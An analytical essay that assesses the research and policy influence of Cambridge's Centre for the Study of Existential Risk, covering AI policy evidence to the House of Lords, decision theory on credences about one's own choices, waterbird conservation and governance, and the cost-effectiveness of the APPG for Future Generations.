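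A larger opportunity came that June, when the House of Lords appointed its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee's *Call for evidence* (2017) set a deadline of 6 September and a limit of six pages. In CSER's three-part submission, *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Simon Beard and his contributors argued that the committee should care about who receives the benefits of AI as well as how large they are. They then discussed how future advances could pose catastrophic risks, and how government intervention could make matters worse as well as better. CFI sent a separate submission, written mainly by its executive director, Stephen Cave.

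The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence took up misuse much more readily than catastrophe. *AI in the UK*, which it published in April 2018, cites the malicious-use report's warning about mass spear phishing. It also recommends that funders require AI researchers to show awareness of how others might misuse their work, which is close to the malicious-use report's second recommendation. The resemblance does not prove influence, since the malicious-use report appeared only weeks before the committee finished, and FHI had separately sent evidence on phishing. The peers were dismissive about superintelligent machines and placed the real risks and opportunities in matters of "a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature".

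The two documents also report a survey result differently. Brundage and colleagues write that 62 per cent of respondents at the 2017 Black Hat security conference expected attackers to use AI within twelve months. The peers give the same figure for the share who believed that hackers were already using machine learning. The figure therefore needs to be checked against the original poll.

CSER was mentioned again in November 2018, when the Lords debated the committee's findings. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018) records that Lord Browne quoted Avin on the slow progress of United Nations talks about autonomous weapons, which three CSER researchers were about to attend in Geneva. The quotation shows that a legislator found the centre's work useful, but not that the government changed its position.

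### Predicting your own choice

Yang Liu and Huw Price spent part of 2017 on the much more abstract question of whether someone can have a credence about what she will do while she is still deciding. A credence is a number between 0 and 1 that decision theorists use to represent a person's confidence in a claim. A draft of Liu and Price's main paper on the question was circulating by December 2017, and the journal version is *Heart of DARCness* (2019). The title refers to "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences", philosopher Alan Hájek's name for the view that people cannot have such credences.

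Hájek rejects this view. A person may be 50 per cent confident at noon that she will order red wine that evening, and certain once she has ordered it. If her credence disappears while she deliberates and then returns, her beliefs have changed in a way that the standard rules of probability do not allow. He also argues that it would be strange if an observer could assign a probability to her choice when she could not, since she usually knows more about herself than the observer does.

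Liu and Price answer that such gaps are ordinary. A detective who was 75 per cent sure that the butler did it finds new evidence at lunch and spends the afternoon thinking it over. During that afternoon, it would be misleading to say she is still 75 per cent sure, but she has not yet reached a new figure. Anyone who takes time to revise a belief will have such a gap, and deliberating is a way of revising one's beliefs about what one will do.

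The deeper argument uses an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally answer by considering the weather, not by looking for evidence about your own mind. Choices work the same way. Suppose the owner of a guest house asks whether you will have toast this morning, and then whether you expect to order it. If you haven't decided, you would normally answer the second question by answering the first. You could instead predict your order from your past breakfasts, but you would then be forecasting your own behaviour as you would a stranger's, and would have stopped making up your mind.

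The outside reviewer who assessed CSER for donors that December objected that even an undecided person, if forced to bet on her own choice, would presumably take one side at some odds, and that those odds would reveal her credence.

Liu and Price's *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019) contains a reply. It uses the method of Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who in 1926 defined degrees of belief through the bets a person would accept. Take first a bet that pays γ if it rains and δ if it does not. With a credence *p* in rain, its expected value is

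*p*γ + (1 − *p*)δ

so her willingness to accept it reveals something about *p*. Now let the bet pay γ if she orders toast and δ if she doesn't, and let *u* be the value she places on having toast rather than going without. Ordering gives her *u* + γ, and going without gives her δ. She should order if *u* + γ is greater than δ, and no credence appears anywhere in the comparison.

If toast is worth 2 to her, for example, and the bet pays 10 if she goes without and nothing if she orders it, she will accept the bet and skip the toast. Her acceptance doesn't show that she expected to go without, because she would have ordered toast if nobody had offered the bet. A smaller stake does not solve the problem. With a penny at stake, she can decide about breakfast first and then bet on what she has decided. If she had to bet now and order tomorrow, her bet would be a genuine forecast, but Liu and Price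 accept that people can have credences about their future choices.

This defeats the objection as the reviewer put it, but it does not show that such credences are impossible. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz can reply that they exist and that bets are a poor way to measure them. Liu and Price largely concede this. They accept that their thesis would be false if "credence" were defined broadly enough to include a stored record of an earlier belief or a prediction from a phone in the person's pocket. They therefore think much of the dispute is about words.

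That diagnosis is harder to apply to a puzzle called Death in Damascus. A woman can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who is good at predicting her, will probably be waiting wherever she goes. The more she leans towards fleeing, the more reason she has to think that Death is in Aleppo, and the better staying looks. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) models her deliberation as a changing probability of fleeing. In the paper's example, it settles at 0.474. Liu and Price could call that number a partly formed intention, as they do with similar models by the philosopher James Joyce. But she also uses it as evidence about where Death is, which is normally the role of a belief.

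### How much credit CSER deserves

The same reviewer had criticised CSER a year earlier for putting no research online in several years, and now acknowledged that it listed some. The reviewer thought Liu's work on the foundations of decision theory was valuable for AI safety in general, but could not see how the paper on deliberation was directly relevant. This seems fair, as neither of the two deliberation papers depends on any claim about AI.

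The reviewer's wider doubt was about workshops and outreach, which outsiders can rarely evaluate. Ideally workshops lead to papers, which donors can judge instead. The Oxford workshop did lead to one, the malicious-use report, so it deserved more credit than anyone could have given it in December 2017, two months before the report came out. CSER has to share that credit, since only four of the report's 26 authors worked there, although Avin was listed second in order of contribution.

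The reviewer also believed that progress would come from persuading AI researchers through technical work, and that pressing governments for regulation could alienate those researchers. The report is some evidence against dividing the two approaches so sharply, because it addressed both researchers and governments and OpenAI staff helped to write it. Ó hÉigeartaigh later said that the report had significantly influenced the debate, and valued it for raising questions about openness and responsibility before AI became more powerful. However, he had helped to write it himself. OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 is weak evidence of the report's influence, since its staff had worked on the proposals and may already have held those views.

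## Comparisons between countries: environmental governance and future generations

CSER's environmental researchers had decades of measurements from many countries, which its researchers on engineered organisms and AI lacked. Their main paper, *Successful conservation of global waterbird populations depends on effective governance* (Amano, Székely and colleagues), appeared online in *Nature* on 20 December 2017. CSER's students used a looser comparison between countries to design a parliamentary group for future generations.

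### Waterbirds and governance

Waterbirds are a convenient indicator of the health of wetlands because volunteers count them every year. Amano and colleagues took about 2.5 million counts of 461 species at 25,769 sites, made between 1990 and 2013, from the International Waterbird Census and North America's Christmas Bird Count. They divided the map into squares about 96 km across and estimated how each species had changed in each square. In simplified notation, the model for the expected count μ at one site in one year is

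log(μ) = α + β + γ + δ

Here α accounts for some sites always holding more birds than others, β is the effect of that year in that square, γ accounts for the tendency of neighbouring squares to be similar, and δ is the remaining variation. The trend is the slope of β over the years. The model also adjusts each square's β towards the yearly value for the wider population, so estimates for squares with few counts are based partly on data from the other squares.

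The team then averaged the trends across species in each of 2,079 squares and looked for predictors of these averages. It tested changes in surface water, human population, cropland, temperature and rainfall, along with economic growth, the share of sites inside protected areas, and governance. The governance score was the mean of six international indicators, including political stability, the rule of law and control of corruption.

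Governance was the strongest predictor of changes in waterbird numbers. Numbers fell most in South America, by an average of 0.95 per cent a year, or 21 per cent over 25 years. They also fell steeply in Western and Central Asia, and rose in Europe. Greater coverage by protected areas was associated with rising numbers only where governance was more effective. Amano and colleagues suggest plausible reasons, such as poor control of hunting and water use. In Iran, some protected wetlands have dried out completely.

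These results don't show that better governance would restore bird numbers. Well-governed countries are usually rich, and the correlation between governance and income per head was 0.76. The team therefore left income out of its main model and ran a second version with income in place of governance. It reports that its main conclusions held, but because neither model included both, the analysis can't separate the effect of governance from that of income. Each country also has a single governance score, so a hundred squares in Brazil don't provide a hundred independent tests of governance. The counts start in 1990, and if Western Europe had already lost its most vulnerable wetlands by then, some of the later increase in its bird numbers could be recovery from a low point.

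*Protected areas have a mixed impact on waterbirds, but management helps* (Wauchope, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used a better design to answer part of the question. It compared protected sites with similar unprotected ones, both before and after protection began, and covered 1,506 protected areas and 27,055 local waterbird populations. Six of the 2017 paper's nine authors took part.

An invented example shows why all four measurements matter. A lake has 200 ducks before it becomes a reserve and 240 afterwards, while a similar lake without protection goes from 100 to 150. Protection may have had no effect, or even done harm, because the reserve's ducks increased by 20 per cent while the other lake's increased by 50 per cent. The reserve would still look successful if you compared it only with its own past, or only compared the two lakes today.

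Such reversals were common. Comparing only before and after gave a different result from the full design for 37 per cent of populations, and comparing only protected and unprotected sites did so for 50 per cent. Wauchope and colleagues cite the 2017 paper as an example of the second kind, although it controlled for several other influences. With the full design, protection helped 27 per cent of populations, harmed 21 per cent and had no detectable effect on 48 per cent; the models failed for the rest. Managing a site for waterbirds was consistently associated with better results, but governance was not.

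This weakens the claim that protected areas work only in well-governed countries. It does not test the broader association between governance and bird numbers, because each reserve was matched with a site within 500 km, and therefore often in a country with similar governance. The data also came disproportionately from Europe, North America and East Asia, which makes an effect of poor governance harder to detect. *Political instability and weak governance lead to loss of species*, the University of Cambridge's publicity for the 2017 paper, was too confident in reporting that protected areas "simply did not benefit biodiversity" in weakly governed nations.

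### Extinction and geoengineering

From 27 February to 1 March 2017, the Vatican's academies of sciences and social sciences held a workshop on biological extinction. Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist and CSER adviser, helped to organise it and later co-edited the resulting book, *Biological Extinction* (2019). In a statement, the participants estimated that species were being lost at about 1,000 times the historical rate and warned that as many as half of all species might be gone by the end of the century. Such estimates depend heavily on extrapolation because biologists have not yet described most species.

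Even if the figures are right, they don't by themselves show that biodiversity loss is an existential risk. The argument that it is one is that people depend on pollinators, fisheries and living soils that nobody knows how to replace on a global scale, and that extinction is irreversible. Avin's classification of catastrophic risks includes ecosystems as a critical system for this reason. Biodiversity loss could also make it harder for survivors of another disaster to rebuild.

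But nobody has convincingly explained how the loss of wild species could end civilisation. Most of humanity's calories come from a few domesticated crops, and the human population has grown enormously while other species have died out. A 21 per cent fall in a continent's waterbirds is a serious loss, but it is far from the failure of a system that people need to survive. I find it more defensible to treat biodiversity loss as something that could worsen other catastrophes than as an existential risk in its own right.

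CSER's geoengineering workshop, held the same winter, concerned a possible remedy for climate change that carries its own risks. Geoengineering is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, for example by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Adrian Currie's paper from this work, "Geoengineering tensions" (2018), argues that the rules needed to make such research safe may conflict with what makes science productive. Scientists gain credit by publishing new results in their own specialities. But a geoengineering experiment may affect people who never agreed to it, so its governance has to involve more than scientists, and the researchers need to know about politics and ethics as well as atmospheric science. If the rules ignore how scientists gain credit, good researchers may avoid the field or treat oversight as an obstacle.

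A British project had already run into this difficulty in 2012, when its scientists cancelled a plan to spray water from a tethered balloon, citing the lack of rules for such tests and a patent application by people connected with the project. Currie's argument is conceptual, however, and does not measure how much research a given rule would deter.

### How six countries represent future people

People who are not yet born cannot vote, and politicians gain little from protecting them. In *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making*, Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2018) compared the structure, powers and independence of six institutions that other governments had set up to address this problem. All three were members of a Cambridge student society that CSER had helped to set up. They judged each institution's success by its influence on decisions, its contribution to public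 debate, and how long it lasted.

| Institution | Dates given in the study | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Finland: Committee for the Future | 1993 onwards | Parliamentary committee that researches and advises |
| Israel: Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | Could propose bills, and in effect veto them |
| Scotland: Futures Forum | 2005 onwards | Research, events and public debate |
| Hungary: Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008–2012 | Investigated complaints and took legal action over the environment |
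| Singapore: Centre for Strategic Futures | 2009 onwards | Advises and trains officials from the Prime Minister's Office |
| Wales: Future Generations Commissioner | 2016 onwards | Reviews 44 public bodies and makes recommendations they must follow |

The two institutions that could most directly obstruct others were the ones that failed. Hungary's commissioner took on more than 200 substantive cases a year, until a new government merged the post with three others and cut its powers and budget. In Israel, nobody replaced the first commissioner when his five-year term ended. The official reason was cost, but members of parliament also complained that the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work.

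Finland's committee has little formal power. Jones and colleagues attributed its long life to support from all parties, an existing tradition of research on the future, and a membership of 17 parliamentarians whose colleagues take their findings seriously. They concluded that a new British institution should start with few powers and build support, but acknowledged that politicians may tolerate only an institution too weak to protect anyone.

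Six cases are too few to establish that strong powers cause abolition. Hungary's commissioner post ended during a wholesale rewriting of the constitution, and Israel's had a fixed term. The study also describes Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, which the government scrapped in 2010 even though it had only advisory powers. Wales is evidence against the link, because its commissioner has stronger powers than Finland's committee and the post passed to a second holder in 2023. Longevity is also an imperfect measure of success, because a body that never troubles the government may last for decades.

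An All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) suited this cautious approach. APPGs are cross-party groups of MPs and peers with no formal powers or public funding. Jones and colleagues thought ten interested parliamentarians would be enough to start one, whereas a formal committee would need Parliament's agreement. A group could bring ministers and campaigners together, make the subject less partisan, and perhaps lead to a joint committee of both Houses that checked every government bill. They rejected a proposal to give randomly chosen citizens a veto over legislation because institutions with vetoes had not lasted. They considered an annual debate tokenistic and a Royal Commission too temporary.

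They also wanted any new institution to have an explicit duty to consider existential risks from technology, and wrote that only Israel's had covered technological risk. That claim does not fit their account of Finland, whose committee must consider the effects of technological development on society.

### From student project to parliamentary group

The students had carried out their first recommendation before the paper was published in February 2018. Jones and another Cambridge student, Tildy Stokes, founded the APPG for Future Generations, which first met in October 2017. According to CSER, the members elected the Cambridge MP Daniel Zeichner as chair and Bambos Charalambous as vice chair, with Cheryl Gillan and CSER's co-founder Martin Rees as officers. CSER provided the secretariat, which students ran. CSER counted seventeen MPs and peers besides Zeichner at the public launch in Parliament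 on 22 January 2018.

The group became much more active after March 2019, when Sam Hilton, a former civil servant, and Caroline Baylon, a security researcher, took over from the student volunteers. Membership grew from 23 that month to 108 in June 2021. By June 2022 the group had received over $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*. Both funders support work on risks to humanity's long-term future. The secretariat later moved to the Centre for Policy Foresight, a think tank that Hilton and Baylon directed, according to the APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat*.

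Its most visible campaign was for a law modelled on the Welsh one. Lord Bird, founder of *The Big Issue* and later the group's co-chair, used the group's paper *Lessons for a UK Future Generations Bill* (2019) to draft a private member's bill that would have made the government set national wellbeing goals and report on progress towards them. In March 2020 the government replied it could not support the bill as it stood.

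The secretariat helped to redraft Bird's bill to appeal to the Conservative majority. The new version came first in the Lords ballot in May 2021, and the Conservative MP Simon Fell introduced a version in the Commons that June. Only three peers spoke against Bird's bill in the main Lords debate, but neither version became law. Private members' bills rarely do, and campaigners often use them mainly for publicity.

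The group lost its registration in March 2024 for a reason that the students' study had not considered. Baylon had been running the secretariat alone by 2023, and when a family emergency took her to the United States early in 2024, there was no money for a replacement. Hilton describes this in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, posted under his username, weeatquince (2025). He reports that the group has since registered again, with new officers, and resumed events in November 2025. Its inquiry into long-term policymaking, for which it had interviewed former heads of the civil service and a Nobel laureate, was still unpublished.

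### The price of a policy win

Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, estimated that the group achieved one key policy win for roughly every £35,000 it spent. They were assessing their own work over the thirteen months to June 2021, when the group cost about £63,500 and claimed two wins.

One was the Scottish National Party's promise, in its manifesto for the 2021 election, of a law requiring public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The secretariat had helped Philippa Whitford, one of the party's MPs, to draft a resolution on future generations, which the party's conference passed in November 2020. The other was the UK government's commitment in March 2021 to review how it assesses national risks. Hilton had written a paper recommending changes, the Cabinet Office had emailed him in November 2020 about a review, and the Deputy National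 Security Adviser later thanked him for contributing.

Brian and Hilton gave each win two percentages. "Attribution" is the group's share of the useful work outsiders did to bring about the change, so the shares of all the organisations involved add up to 100 per cent. "Counterfactual impact" is the chance that the change would not have happened without the group. These figures can add up to far more than 100 per cent, because if ten organisations each supply a necessary step, all ten can claim 100 per cent. A donor who adds up their reports will then count one reform ten times.

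The report does not show how it arrived at £35,000, but weighting the wins by attribution gives almost exactly that figure. Hilton revised the percentages in 2025, which changes the result considerably:

| How the wins are counted | Total credited | Cost per win |
|---|---|---|
| Two full wins | 2.00 | £31,750 |
| Attribution in 2021: Scotland 95%, risk review 85% | 1.80 | about £35,300 |
| Attribution in 2025: Scotland 45%, risk review 50% | 0.95 | about £66,800 |
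| Attribution in 2025, risk review only | 0.50 | £127,000 |

The last two rows are approximate because Hilton's new figure of 50 per cent covers both the risk review and an earlier success, a House of Lords committee on risk planning. He lowered both figures because other organisations had done much of the later work. He also lowered his rating of the Scottish result from medium to low. By December 2025 Scotland had consulted on a law but had no commissioner, and he thought a member's bill on the subject was unlikely to pass before the 2026 election. The last row shows the cost if the Scottish promise does not count as a win.

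The risk review has produced more results. Hilton found that the public risk register had become more detailed, and the government now looks five years ahead instead of two for some risks. The register still omitted very unlikely disasters such as a super-eruption. He rated the improvement as probably medium, down from high.

His counterfactual figures did not change, and the one for the risk review, 67 per cent, is hard to defend. Brian and Hilton wrote that they would originally have put the chance of the review happening anyway at below 10 per cent. They raised it to about a third because success had come so easily that the government might already have been planning something similar. They advised other campaigners to make sure they were "pushing on doors that will open if pushed". This is sensible advice for getting results, but it makes the results harder to credit to the campaigner,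 since a government that is easily persuaded may have been about to act anyway.

The group's broader evidence lacks a comparison to show what would have happened without the group. The group reported that parliamentarians were using the phrase "future generations" 3.6 times as often as in 2013. But it did not exist until 2017, and debates about climate change and the pandemic would have encouraged the phrase anyway.

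Giving What We Can, which advises donors, used to recommend the group on the strength of an outside evaluation by the charity Founders Pledge. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* cites press attention and nine well-attended sessions on long-term policy among its evidence. Those are signs of activity, and Hilton himself now criticises organisations that report meetings and press mentions as impact.

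A proper outside evaluation would start with a dated list of everything the group asked for, so that failures counted as well as successes. Wauchope and colleagues did something similar by publishing their analysis plan before looking closely at their data. The group did set targets in advance, and met 59 per cent of them by its own count, but its policy targets were too general to help much, because any one attributable change would have met the first. The evaluator would then need government emails and drafts showing when officials first considered a risk review, and interviews with officials who had no connection to the group. The hardest part would be finding a comparison, perhaps similar proposals that reached the same officials without a secretariat's support. If the government adopted those about as often, the £63,500 had much less effect than the group believed.
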